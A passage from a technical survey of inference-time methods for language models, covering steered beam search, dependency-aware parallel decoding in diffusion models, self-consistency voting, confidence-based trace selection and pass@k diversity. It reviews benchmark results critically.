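| Qwen3.5-2B | 63.2 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 43.6 | 43.2 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 45.8 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the best result is 64.0% of 500 problems solved, which is 35 more than with beam search but only 7 more than with power sampling. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the lead over power sampling could easily be chance. Power sampling was probably run carefully, because four of the five researchers had also developed this version of it.

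Tan and colleagues report that their method was best or tied for best in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was DeepSeek-Math-7B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where power sampling solved 53.7% and the contrastive method at most 51.8%. But the count of 11 uses whichever of the two strengths (λ) did better in each case, and a user has to choose one beforehand. With λ fixed at 0.25, the method beat the better version of power sampling in 8 of the 12 cases. With λ fixed at 0.7, it did so in 7 and tied in one.

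The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, are hard to interpret. Guessing would give 25%, but 17 of the 28 reported scores are lower, and ordinary sampling with the smallest model scored 2%. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that low, so the model probably often failed to give a readable letter in the requested format or ran out of tokens before answering. Some of the improvement on GPQA may come from finishing and formatting answers properly rather than from better reasoning about science.

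An experiment with neutral prompts supports the idea that the meaning of the two sentences matters. When the sentences assigned the response to "control group one" or "control group two", the smallest model solved 38.0% of MATH500, slightly less than the 39.8% it solved with no added sentence. With "excellent" and "wrong", it solved 50.9%. This is higher than either result for the same model in the main comparison, which suggests that the settings differed or that results vary considerably between runs.

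The researchers also tried using ten pairs of sentences to choose among 16 finished answers. The gains were marginal, so the method seems to help mainly by redirecting the search midway. The pair about reasoning did best overall. A pair that contrasted an "internally consistent" response with one that contradicts itself ranked near the bottom on MATH500, even though one might expect consistency to matter in mathematics.

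The extra scoring makes the method use about 1.5 times as much compute as beam search with 16 beams. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave ordinary beam search 24 beams, which took longer than the contrastive method on both 7-billion-parameter models. The better contrastive setting still scored 1.0 to 8.9 points higher on MATH500 across all four models.

### Searching harder with an imperfect score

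A wider search finds texts with higher scores, but those texts are better only if the score remains accurate at the top of its range. Over-optimisation occurs when the search finds texts that score well because of a flaw in the score. Suppose that one continuation in a hundred is a repetitive loop, and that loops score highest because each repetition is easy to predict. The search will then choose a loop whenever it finds one, which happens 4% of the time with 4 candidates, 15% with 16, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. With 256 candidates the search would be nearly useless, even if it helped with 4.

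Random errors in the scores are less dangerous than systematic flaws. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the quality of the text, a wider search still finds better texts on average, though quality improves less than the scores do. Systematic flaws can do serious damage, and a small test may miss them because the texts whose scores they inflate are rare.

The beam-search tests by Tan and colleagues cover too narrow a range of beam counts to show how soon this happens. Going from 16 to 24 beams raised accuracy on MATH500 by 2 to 3 points for three models and lowered it by 0.7 points for the smallest. Their tests of different steering strengths (λ) are more suggestive, since a higher λ also optimises the score harder. On GPQA, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.7 lowered accuracy from 31.3% to 23.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.9% to 25.8% for DeepSeek-Math-7B, while the two smaller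 models improved slightly. Over-optimisation would explain the losses, but so would a change in how many answers were readable.

Diffusion language models provide much clearer evidence. Each pass through the network gives a separate probability distribution for every empty position, and the decoder must choose which positions to fill. Decoders commonly fill the positions where the model is most confident, which amounts to a search over positions with confidence as the score.

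*DAPD* tested three confidence-based methods on LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The methods solved about 76% of grade-school mathematics problems when they had to complete the text in four blocks from left to right, but only between 7% and 26% when they could choose freely among all 256 positions. Confidence favors tokens that are easy to predict, whether or not they make a good solution. Most of the drop came from the end-of-text marker, which is easy to predict at late positions, so the decoder put it there early and cut the solution short. Suppressing the marker raised accuracy to between 65% and 69%.

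### How much a diffusion model can fill at once

Because filling dependent positions together leads to errors such as "Harry Wars", the time a decoder can save depends on how many positions are nearly independent. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* that ordinary reasoning may have few such positions. They found that a confidence-based decoder that could fill any empty position filled the leftmost one in 73% of steps with LLaDA and 92% with Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model that started out as a left-to-right model.

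Filling positions in random order avoided this pattern, but accuracy on mathematics problems generally collapsed. Li and colleagues attribute the left-to-right order largely to the training text, in which each step builds on earlier ones. When they trained LLaDA further on long reasoning traces, the share of leftmost choices rose from 73% to 81%. If they are right, a better choice of positions can only exploit independence that already exists between parts of a solution.

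### Measuring dependence between empty positions

*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* gives an exact definition of dependence between two empty positions. Fill position j with a token y_j drawn from the model's prediction, and measure how much the prediction for position i changes. The average change is one entry in a matrix:

D_ij = average over y_j of TVD( p(Y_i | text so far), p(Y_i | text so far, y_j) )

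In the example with two titles, the second word is "Potter" or "Wars" with equal probability. If the first word is "Harry", the probability of "Potter" rises from 0.5 to 1, and the same happens to "Wars" if the first word is "Star". The prediction changes by 0.5 in both cases, so D is 0.5. A decoder that draws the two words independently also gets a wrong pair with probability 0.5. These two quantities are always equal for two positions if the model's predictions are consistent with each other, so the entry measures the error from filling both positions at once.

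Computing the whole matrix takes an extra pass for each empty position, which would cancel out the time saved. The method, DEMASK, therefore trains a small network to predict the matrix from the diffusion model's activations in a single pass. The training data came from real measurements of this kind on 100,000 responses. At each step, the decoder then does the following:

1. Select the leftmost empty position.
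2. Among the positions where the most likely token has a probability above 90%, find the one that depends least on those already selected.
3. Add it if the total dependence stays within a limit, and repeat. Otherwise, fill all the selected positions.

With the true matrix, the limit also bounds the total variation distance between filling the positions together and filling them one after another. The main experiments used a limit of 0.04. The proof assumes that several tokens together never affect a position more than the sum of their separate effects. In tests with groups of up to six tokens on Dream, this assumption failed in fewer than 6% of cases.

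Those cases may matter a lot in arithmetic. *DAPD* uses an artificial dataset in which one digit is the sum of two others, modulo 3. Either of the two digits alone gives no information about the sum, so every pairwise entry is zero, even though the two together determine it. A decoder that relied on the matrix alone would fill all three positions at once and be wrong two-thirds of the time. DEMASK's confidence threshold would prevent that here, since each digit has a probability of only one-third.

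### Using attention to choose positions

*DAPD* uses attention between the empty positions instead of training a predictor. It averages how much two positions attend to each other in the last 30% of layers and links them if the result exceeds a threshold. The decoder starts with positions that have strong links to many others and a confident prediction. It selects each position unless that position is linked to one already selected, then fills all the selected positions at once. Once fewer than half the positions remain empty, it also uses a 90% confidence threshold to speed up decoding.

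Two positions with no direct link can still depend on each other through a third. Suppose three blanks must contain the same name, and the network links the first to the second and the second to the third. Filling the first and third together can produce two different names. *DAPD* allows this because ruling out indirect links as well would leave very few positions to fill at once.

*DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) uses attention differently, adding up how much each empty position attends to the text already filled in and choosing the positions with the highest totals. Each total estimates how much a position depends on existing text, which helps to decide whether that position is ready to fill, but it doesn't measure whether two empty positions conflict. To fill several positions at once, *DOS* adds an existing method that limits their combined uncertainty.

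The table compares the three methods with confidence-based ones on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems. DAPD and DOS used LLaDA, DEMASK used Dream, and the settings also differed, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Positions it fills together | Its result | Confidence-based result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPD | Those with no strong attention link | 71.7% in 49 passes | 76.8% in 73 passes |
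| DOS, with the uncertainty limit | Those attending most to existing text | 84.6% in 163 passes | 83.4% in 121 passes |
| DEMASK | Those with little predicted effect on each other | 82.8%, 1.8 times as fast as one token per pass | 82.0%, 1.1 times as fast |

DEMASK has the best combination of accuracy and speed on GSM8K, but its settings and its competitor's were chosen using that benchmark. On three other benchmarks, DEMASK averaged 53.3% at 1.9 times the speed of the one-token baseline, while the competitor averaged 53.1% at 1.3 times the speed. Filling one token at a time from left to right averaged 53.0%, also at 1.3 times the speed. DEMASK's benefit is therefore mainly speed. Avoiding dependent positions still seems necessary, since simpler rules that always fill two tokens per pass lowered the average to between 36% and 40%.

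DAPD traded some accuracy for speed on GSM8K, but did better elsewhere. On a set of short programming tasks, it solved 40.4% in 38 passes, compared with 20.6% in 42 passes for the same confidence-based method. That method also reached 40.4% when it ran without blocks and with the end-of-text marker suppressed, but it needed 153 passes. DAPD also saved time when a single prompt contained five unrelated trivia questions, a case where many positions are independent. It worked on all the answers at once and finished in 66 passes, compared with 124 for the fastest competitor, at almost the same accuracy.

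DAPD did less well on a benchmark designed to test parallel decoding under strong dependencies. In one of four groups of tasks, turning words into sentences, it scored 88.2 and the best competitor 78.2. In the other three, which included puzzles and reordering lists, at least one competitor scored higher. Its results on Dream are difficult to judge because DAPD and its competitors all scored far below what the model can do. DAPD solved 56.0% of GSM8K and the best competitor 47.7%, but *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding* reports 81.2% for the same model filling one token per pass, and Zhou and colleagues report 81.5% for a confidence-based decoder working in blocks. Differences in prompts and length may account for part of the gap.

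Most of DOS's apparent advantage also depends on the setting. When the whole text was treated as one block and filled one token at a time, DOS solved 84.3% of GSM8K with LLaDA, while choosing by confidence solved 31.7%. With blocks of 32 tokens, the confidence rule reached 82.6%, so the large gap probably comes more from the problem with end-of-text markers than from DOS's use of dependencies. On Dream, DOS with blocks solved 80.3% of the same problems, while the best competitor solved 84.1%, though DOS did better on MATH500.

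### Whether attention shows causal dependence

The matrix D can reasonably be called "causal" because it is defined by intervening to set one token and observing how the prediction for another position changes. DEMASK learns to predict the results of such interventions from ones its developers carried out. However, the causation is within the model's predictions, and a larger entry in one direction doesn't mean that one word is the source of the other. D_ij and D_ji would be equal if all of the model's predictions came from a single joint distribution, so they differ only when the predictions are inconsistent with each other.

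Attention weights, by contrast, come from a single pass without any intervention, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they needn't correspond to causal dependence. The best evidence for them comes from an artificial dataset in *DAPD*, where the true connections are known. Attention in the last two layers of small, specially trained models separated connected from unconnected pairs with an AUC of 93%. The result is strong, but it covers nine-token sequences of three symbols, and it compares attention with the structure of the data, not with the effect of filling a position.

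The choice of layer raises further doubts. In the same small models, the first layer was much less informative, with an AUC of 73%. But DOS solved 84.2% of GSM8K problems using only LLaDA's first layer, nearly as many as with its best layer. The two findings don't contradict each other, because DOS measures attention to existing text, not between empty positions. They do suggest that DOS may work for a simpler reason, such as favouring positions close to existing text, which would also keep it from filling the end too early.

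Good accuracy therefore can't show that attention measures causal influence. A direct test would compute D by filling positions in a full-sized model and compare it with the attention between the same positions. Dream would be a natural choice, since *DAPD* used its attention and *DEMASK* has already measured its dependencies. Until a test shows that the two agree closely, attention is better described as an estimate of dependence that is quick to compute than as a measure of causal influence.

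## Self-consistency and the choice between complete answers

Beam search spends its extra computation on building one good text. A decoder can instead use it to sample several complete answers and choose among them. The best-known way to do this is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 reasoning traces for each question and returned the most frequent final answer:

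answer = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

Here a_i is the final answer of trace i, and 1(a_i = a) is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The vote depends only on these final answers, not on the reasoning in the traces.

On GSM8K, the grade-school problems, voting over 40 traces raised the accuracy of PaLM (540 billion parameters) from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of LaMDA (137 billion) from 17.1% to 27.7%. The baseline was greedy decoding with one trace, so the two methods didn't use the same amount of compute. Wang and colleagues also report that voting beat beam search.

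Voting improved LaMDA's score even though the model is usually wrong, because the right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. If a model writes the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. Wang and colleagues expected this pattern because correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Voting doesn't help when the right answer is rare. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four words, LaMDA scored 8.2% with and without voting.

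The researchers also tried taking the model's own probabilities into account. The table shows the results for PaLM on GSM8K.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One greedy trace | 56.5% |
| Most frequent answer | 74.4% |
| Votes weighted by average probability per token | 74.1% |
| Votes weighted by the probability of the whole text | 59.9% |
| Highest average probability per token, ignoring the number of votes | 22.1% |

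The average probability per token was nearly the same for all traces, so weighting by it hardly changed the vote. The probability of a whole trace varies far more because it shrinks with every token, so weighting by it can let a few short or predictable traces outweigh the rest. The last rule ignored how many traces gave each answer, which held nearly all the useful information, and it did much worse than a single greedy trace.

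### Voting after steering

Steering changes what the model writes in each sample, whereas voting leaves the samples alone and compares their answers. A decoder can do both, but voting will magnify whatever the steering did. In the earlier example, where the answer is always 12 (correct) or 15, the model reached 12 in 53% of samples, and a bonus for influence at λ = 5 reduced this to 35%. With two possible answers and an odd number n of independent samples, each correct with probability p, the chance that the vote is right is

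P(vote is right) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are correct. The table applies the formula to three of the earlier rules.

| Samples | No steering | Bonus for influence, λ = 5 | Bonus for candidate value, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 35% | 64% |
| 3 | 54% | 28% | 71% |
| 11 | 58% | 15% | 84% |
| 101 | 73% | under 0.1% | 99.8% |

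Without steering, the model is only slightly more likely to reach the correct answer, 12, than 15, so a vote over 101 samples still has a 27% chance of giving the wrong answer. With steering by influence, a vote over 101 samples is wrong almost every time, and the samples' agreement would reassure anyone who didn't know the correct answer.

Voting averages out random errors that differ between samples, but it can't remove a bias that all the samples share. If a steered decoder runs new rollouts for each sample, the sampling errors in its scores differ each time and partly cancel in the vote. A probe, by contrast, gives the same candidate the same score whenever the prefix is the same. Because all 101 samples start from the same prefix, a probe that misjudges a token at the start of the answer will misjudge it in every sample.

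### Which questions gain from a vote

How much voting helps depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions, as well as on its average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, three votes raise accuracy to 64.8%, but if it always gets the same 60% of the questions right, voting changes nothing.

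In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) shows that two samples per question, on a set with known answers, largely distinguish these cases. Three votes are certain to raise accuracy if the share of questions with one right and one wrong sample is more than twice the share with two wrong samples. Here are two invented models that are both right 75% of the time.

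| | Both samples right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 78% to 84% |
| Model B | 70% | 10% | 20% | 72% to 79% |

The ranges cover every way the successes could be spread over the questions, given the shares in the table. Voting certainly helps model A, but it could make model B worse. The shares are uncertain because the set of test questions is finite, and Liu gives a method for widening the ranges to account for this. The ranges assume that a vote succeeds only if most samples are right, so voting can do better than the ranges indicate when the wrong answers differ from one another.

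As the number of votes grows, the majority answer to a two-answer question becomes either almost always right or almost always wrong, so accuracy approaches the share of questions the model gets right more than half the time. In Liu's tests, one model was less accurate than another with a single sample but more accurate after voting. The same could happen with two decoders, so a steering method that improves single answers won't necessarily improve accuracy after voting.

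### Picking a trace by its confidence

Best-of-N selection also samples several traces, but it scores each one and returns the answer from the highest-scoring trace. It can therefore return a correct answer that appears in only one trace, if that trace scores highest. Many of these scores measure the model's confidence in its own text, which takes little extra computation. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether such scores depend on the logical links between the steps of a trace.

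They sampled 10 traces per question from three small open models and used three confidence scores. Two were the average log-probability of the tokens and the average entropy of the next-token distributions, where lower entropy means more confidence. The third was self-certainty, which measures how far those distributions are from giving every token the same probability. The researchers then disrupted the scoring while leaving the final answers unchanged. To mask the links between steps, they scored each step without letting the model see the earlier ones:

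full score = average of log p(token | question, earlier steps, this step so far)

masked score = average of log p(token | question, this step so far)

A stronger version hid the question as well. They also shuffled the sentences, and in another test they used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters for scoring. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct, averaged over the three scores and five benchmarks.

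| How the traces were scored | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 48.7% | 29.1% | 31.9% |
| Earlier steps hidden | 49.4% | 28.7% | 31.9% |
| Earlier steps and question hidden | 48.3% | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| Sentences shuffled | 48.4% | 29.0% | 33.0% |
| By a much smaller model | 48.0% | 29.3% | 31.6% |

Kim and Kim conclude that confidence scores mostly reflect fluent wording and familiar answer formats. They report one exception, in which hiding the earlier steps lowered Phi's average from 38.8% to 31.9%, but the 38.8% looks like a copying error. Four of Phi's five normal scores in that comparison are identical to Qwen's, and Phi's normal average is 31.9% in the paper's other tables. Hiding the steps therefore seems to have made no difference for Phi either.

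The absolute figures are also doubtful. Qwen solves 36% of GSM8K in the main results and about 96% in the appendix, which suggests a grading problem in the main tables. In the appendix, shuffling the sentences lowers the average over all models and scores from 57.6% to 56.4%, and using the smaller scoring model lowers it to 56.0%. These effects are still small, but the appendix doesn't repeat the masking test for the ordinary scores.

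A more serious problem is that the scores may have been little better than a random choice to begin with. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, a random choice among Phi's traces would be right 23.9% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the normal scores and 26.3% for the masked ones. If a score barely beats a random choice, disrupting it can't lower accuracy much. When nearly all the traces are right, as with Qwen on MATH500, almost any choice is correct. A better test would use questions where the score has a large advantage over a random choice, and measure how much of that advantage disappears when the score is disrupted.

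### Rewarding dependence on earlier steps

Kim and Kim also propose a score that is meant to isolate the links between steps, the contrastive causality metric:

R_causal = R − α · R̂

R is an ordinary confidence score, R̂ is the masked version, and α is 0.5 in their main test. If R is the average log-probability and α is 1, the metric averages the same kind of log-probability difference as Contrastive Beam Search, but it compares each token's probability with and without the hidden text. At α = 0.5, the score is half confidence and half dependence:

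R − ½R̂ = ½R + ½(R − R̂)

This metric measures upstream dependence, like the masking scores in *Thought Anchors*, but over a whole trace. In the main test, R̂ hides the question as well as the earlier steps, so dependence on the question also improves the score. The metric doesn't distinguish good reasoning from a mistake carried forward. If a trace says that 7 × 8 is 54 and then adds 6 to get 60, the second step depends heavily on the first, but the result is wrong.

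The paper claims that the new metric raised average accuracy from 38.72% with plain self-certainty to 39.11%. The main table supports this, with the new metric ahead on three of the five benchmarks, but the appendix contradicts it. In one appendix table, at α = 0.5, the new metric scores below plain self-certainty for all three models (83.0% against 83.4%, 45.9% against 47.1%, and 44.8% against 45.2%). In another, its overall average is 55.3%, compared with 58.6% for plain self-certainty. The appendix scores are more plausible, so the claimed improvement is unreliable.

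The metric seems to respond more to disruption than plain self-certainty does. In the main table, shuffling the sentences lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point, compared with 0.5 for plain self-certainty, and using the smaller scoring model lowered it by 4.0 points, compared with 2.2. But a score can be sensitive to the links between steps without being better at finding correct answers.

### Counting abandoned attempts

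Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, score a trace by how much of it the model abandoned. They ask a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to turn the trace into a graph of steps and mark those that belong to failed attempts. The score is the failed-step fraction:

FSF = failed steps / all steps

A step counts as failed if the trace gives up on that line of reasoning, whether or not the step itself contains an error. Across ten reasoning models, traces with a lower fraction of failed steps were more often correct than other traces for the same question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, sampling 64 traces per problem and returning the answer from the one with the lowest fraction improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over choosing a trace at random. It also did better than choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least re-checking.

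Feng and colleagues describe this as causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces requires only a correlation, as with the error probe. They also didn't compare their method with voting, the obvious alternative once a decoder has 64 answers. Voting would also take less computation, since Claude has to read all 64 traces before the decoder can choose.

Their second experiment does intervene on the text. They took traces that ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off just before or just after a failed attempt, and sampled eight continuations from each point. In a third version, they replaced the failed attempt with a short summary.

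| Model and failed attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the attempt helped in every case, but the researchers chose these traces because they ended in failure. The chance of success in such a trace has to fall to zero by the end, so going back to an earlier point will tend to raise it whatever the removed text contains. Cutting equally long stretches without failed attempts would show how much of the improvement comes from going back alone. The summaries are a somewhat fairer comparison because they still record that the attempt failed. They recovered most of the improvement in three of the four cases, which suggests that the details of a failed attempt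 can mislead the model even after it has moved on.

### Questions with several right answers

Voting has a different weakness when a question has several correct answers, because they compete with each other for votes. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct but spread evenly over four different answers, while the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. Each correct answer gets about 15% of the votes, so the wrong one wins, and more samples make its victory more certain. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, show that with evenly divided correct answers this happens whenever

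M > ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of correct samples and M is the number of different correct answers. In this case, ρ / (1 − ρ) is 1.5, so even two correct answers would be enough to lose the vote. A perfect checker would succeed if any of the samples were correct, which is almost certain with eight samples (99.9%).

The CALVER method checks answers to questions about cause and effect in the situation that a problem describes. It doesn't measure the influence of tokens or reasoning steps inside the model, so it isn't a causal-influence method in the sense used for steering.

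A typical question gives a diagram of causes and asks which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. With everyday labels, a question might ask about the effect of exercise on heart disease. Age affects both, family history affects only heart disease, and exercise works by lowering blood pressure. Adjusting for age alone is correct, and so is adjusting for both age and family history. Adjusting for blood pressure is wrong because it hides the effect of exercise. If three of eight traces give blood pressure as the answer, two give age alone, two give both age and family history, and one gives no variables, blood pressure wins the vote even though half the traces are correct.

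CALVER requires each trace to follow a fixed six-part format and gives it a point for each part that passes a check. For example, a program tests whether the proposed adjustment removes the confounding in the diagram. CALVER returns the answer from the highest-scoring trace, choosing the earliest if there is a tie. With eight traces, the checks add about 7% overhead to generation.

On 126 questions with several correct answers, CALVER was right 42.1% of the time. On the same traces, voting, a reward model and the model's own confidence each reached about 30%, and a language model acting as judge reached about 27%. When the researchers kept the format checks but removed the validity test, accuracy fell to 23.5%, so the gain came from checking the causal claim. For a model trained to use the format, CALVER's accuracy rose from 38.1% with 4 traces to 57.9% with 32, while voting stopped improving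 after 16 traces and reached 32.5% with 32.

On these questions, however, the checker and the final grading use the same diagram and the same test. This allows a clean comparison of ways to choose an answer, but it also gives CALVER an advantage that few decoders would have. In other tests, the model had to build its own diagram from a text, and the researchers graded the answers against the original diagram. On the most natural prose, CALVER scored 50.9% and voting scored 33.3%. The researchers also tried logic puzzles, using a program to check each proposed solution against the model's own restatement of the puzzle. With four characters in the puzzle, this raised accuracy from 26% to 63%. Each puzzle had only one solution, so correct answers couldn't split the vote, which suggests that an exact check can help for other reasons too.

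Solving a problem directly from one diagram is sometimes more accurate than checking every trace. When a text stated the causes plainly and the model could turn it into a usable diagram, the direct method was right 93 to 97% of the time, compared with 82 to 84% for CALVER. The two were about equal on natural prose. The exactness of the check also seems to matter, because when Vaidya and colleagues trained a model to imitate CALVER's scores, its choices were no better than voting.

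### When influence could add to a vote

CALVER offers the cleanest comparison with voting at nearly equal compute, but it doesn't use influence inside the model. The evidence for methods closer to causal influence is weaker. Park and Lei's look-ahead method for connectives roughly matched self-consistency on one model, and they report that their methods use about half as much compute. The error probe tested by Yuan and colleagues did clearly worse than voting when both used the same 12 traces. Kim and Kim's tables don't include a vote over their 10 traces.

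The candidate-value probe tested by Yang and colleagues could require little extra compute. It intervened up to 64 times in a trace, with about five candidates each time. That is at most about 320 extra one-token passes, a small fraction of the passes needed for a trace of more than 8,000 tokens. Voting needs at least three traces to help, because two can only agree or tie. For a model that is right half the time on two-answer questions, Liu's formulas imply that three votes can raise or lower accuracy by at most 6.25 points. The probe's gain of 4.3 points over ordinary sampling would compare well with that, if it holds up, though voting could gain more on mathematics problems because wrong answers often differ from one another.

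Steering and voting could also work together, mainly on questions where the vote is close. Suppose steering raises the chance of a correct sample by 4.3 points on a question with two possible answers. If the chance was 48%, a vote over 101 samples becomes right 68% of the time instead of 34%. If it was 20%, the vote is still almost certainly wrong, and if it was 80%, the vote was almost certainly right already. The benefit of steering before a vote therefore depends on how many questions have close votes, which can't be determined from a gain in average accuracy.

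A decoder could also leave the samples unchanged and use influence scores to weight their votes. If 60 traces give the wrong answer, 15, and 41 give the correct answer, 12, the correct traces need an average weight at least 1.46 times that of the incorrect ones for 12 to win. The scores would have to separate right from wrong traces for the same question, which Yuan and colleagues' probe did poorly.

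Influence-based scores may be most useful in tasks where voting isn't possible. Wang and colleagues note that self-consistency needs answers from a fixed set, or at least a way to tell whether two texts agree. Two essays or long programs will almost never match word for word, so a decoder has to judge each one separately. An influence-based score could help, but it would need to indicate which text is better as well as which parts of it mattered.

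## Effects on output diversity and calibration

Voting across sampled answers helps only if some of them differ, and steering can make them more alike. If it makes them converge on a wrong answer, the decoder also looks more certain than it should.

### Wording, method and answer

Samples can differ in wording, method or final answer. "So x = 12" and "Thus x = 12" differ only in wording, while a trace that finds 12 by algebra and one that finds it by trial and error differ in method. Token entropy mainly reflects wording, and counting distinct answers ignores both wording and method. Method is the hardest to measure because someone has to read the solutions and decide which ones take the same approach.

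Choosing tokens randomly doesn't guarantee a variety of methods. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) compared two groups of 4-billion-parameter models. The first was trained on solutions with deliberately different strategies, and the second on solutions sampled independently. After reinforcement learning, models in the first group solved 15.4% to 18.0% of held-out problems within 64 attempts. The best model in the second group, trained on eight solutions per problem sampled at a temperature of 1.5, solved 12.3%. With four solutions per problem, the higher temperature slightly lowered the second group's result, from 10.9% to 10.2%. These results concern training data, so they are only indirect evidence about decoding.

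### How each rule changes variety

The earlier example, in which the answer is always 12 (correct) or 15, shows that variety in tokens and variety in answers can change separately. The next table gives the entropy of the choice between "So", "But" and "Thus", and the entropy of the final answer. The maximum is 1.10 for three tokens and 0.69 for two answers.

| Rule | Entropy of the token | Chance of 12 | Entropy of the answer |
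|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.03 | 53% | 0.69 |
| Bonus for influence, λ = 5 | 1.00 | 35% | 0.65 |
| Bonus for candidate value, λ = 5 | 0.76 | 64% | 0.65 |
| Highest candidate value | 0 | 70% | 0.61 |
| Highest influence | 0 | 10% | 0.33 |

Always choosing "But", the token with the highest candidate value, removes all variety at this position. The answers stay almost as varied as before, because the model still samples the rest of the text. The two bonuses leave the answers equally varied, although one favours the correct answer and the other the wrong one.

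A bonus can also increase variety. Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and another has 20%, but the second has a candidate value 10 points higher. At λ = 14 the two become about equally likely, and the choice becomes one-sided again, now favoring the second token, only if the bonus is stronger.

Picking the top-scoring token narrows the output more. If a decoder did this at every position with a probe's scores, all its samples would be identical. An entropy gate avoids that by leaving most positions to ordinary sampling.

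Beam search reduces diversity because it copies the surviving beams and discards the rest. Even if Contrastive Beam Search picked its 4 survivors out of 16 beams at random, any two would have a 20% chance (3 in 15) of being copies of the same beam from the previous round. Two survivors would then share an ancestor about five rounds back on average, or 160 tokens. Selecting by score probably makes that ancestor more recent, because copies share most of their text and therefore most of their score. The beams left at the end of a long solution are therefore likely to share its opening and method. Separate runs of the search can still differ, but Tan and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show how much, because they count only one returned answer per problem.

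### Pass@k and average accuracy

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. Since p is unknown, researchers usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

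pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With two correct answers among eight, this gives 1 − 15/70, or 79%, for k = 4. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the first formula would give 68%, but this shortcut underestimates the true value on average.

Pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a test has two questions, which the model solves 60% and 20% of the time without steering, and 90% and 2% of the time with steering.

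| | Average accuracy | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 40% | 60% | 78% | 92% |
| With steering | 46% | 51% | 54% | 57% |

For a single question, a higher success rate always means a higher pass@k, so a decoder that helped with every question would raise pass@k for every k. Pass@k falls here because steering almost eliminates correct answers to the second question, while a large gain on the first offsets this loss in the average success rate.

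Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a decoder can limit such losses by leaving some samples unsteered. In this example, four steered and four unsteered samples would include at least one correct answer 81% of the time, and on average 43% of the samples would be correct.

Pass@k doesn't measure every kind of diversity. It gives eight copies of one correct solution the same score as eight different correct solutions. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, 2026) used two methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Token entropy, answer entropy and the number of unique answers moved in opposite directions under the two methods, with no overlap between three runs of each. On GSM8K, however, only pass@1 clearly separated the methods, and it favoured the one whose correct solutions were less diverse.

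### Pass@k in the RCTV test

In the RCTV test, Yang and colleagues directly measured pass@k for a decoder steered by candidate value, calculating it from the 128 ordinary continuations they sampled after each steered prefix.

| Rule and maximum number of interventions | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| Probe, 8 | 57.8% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 63.9% |
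| Probe, 16 | 58.5% | 61.2% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| Probe, 32 | 60.1% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| Probe, 64 | 61.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Random candidate, 64 | 59.2% | 61.7% | 63.5% | 65.0% |

The probe did better than ordinary sampling in all 16 comparisons, which is evidence against steering making a model's outputs collapse. With up to 64 interventions, its advantage shrank from 4.0 points at k = 4 to 2.5 at k = 32, which is consistent with steering narrowing the outputs somewhat. But with up to 16 interventions, the advantage grew from 1.4 to 2.8 points, so there is no consistent sign of narrowing.

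The 16 comparisons are not independent, because they use the same 100 problems and baseline, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. The gain is also only partly due to the probe. At k = 32 with up to 64 interventions, choosing candidates at random achieved most of it. With up to 8 interventions, choosing a random candidate and choosing the most probable one both outperformed the probe at every k.

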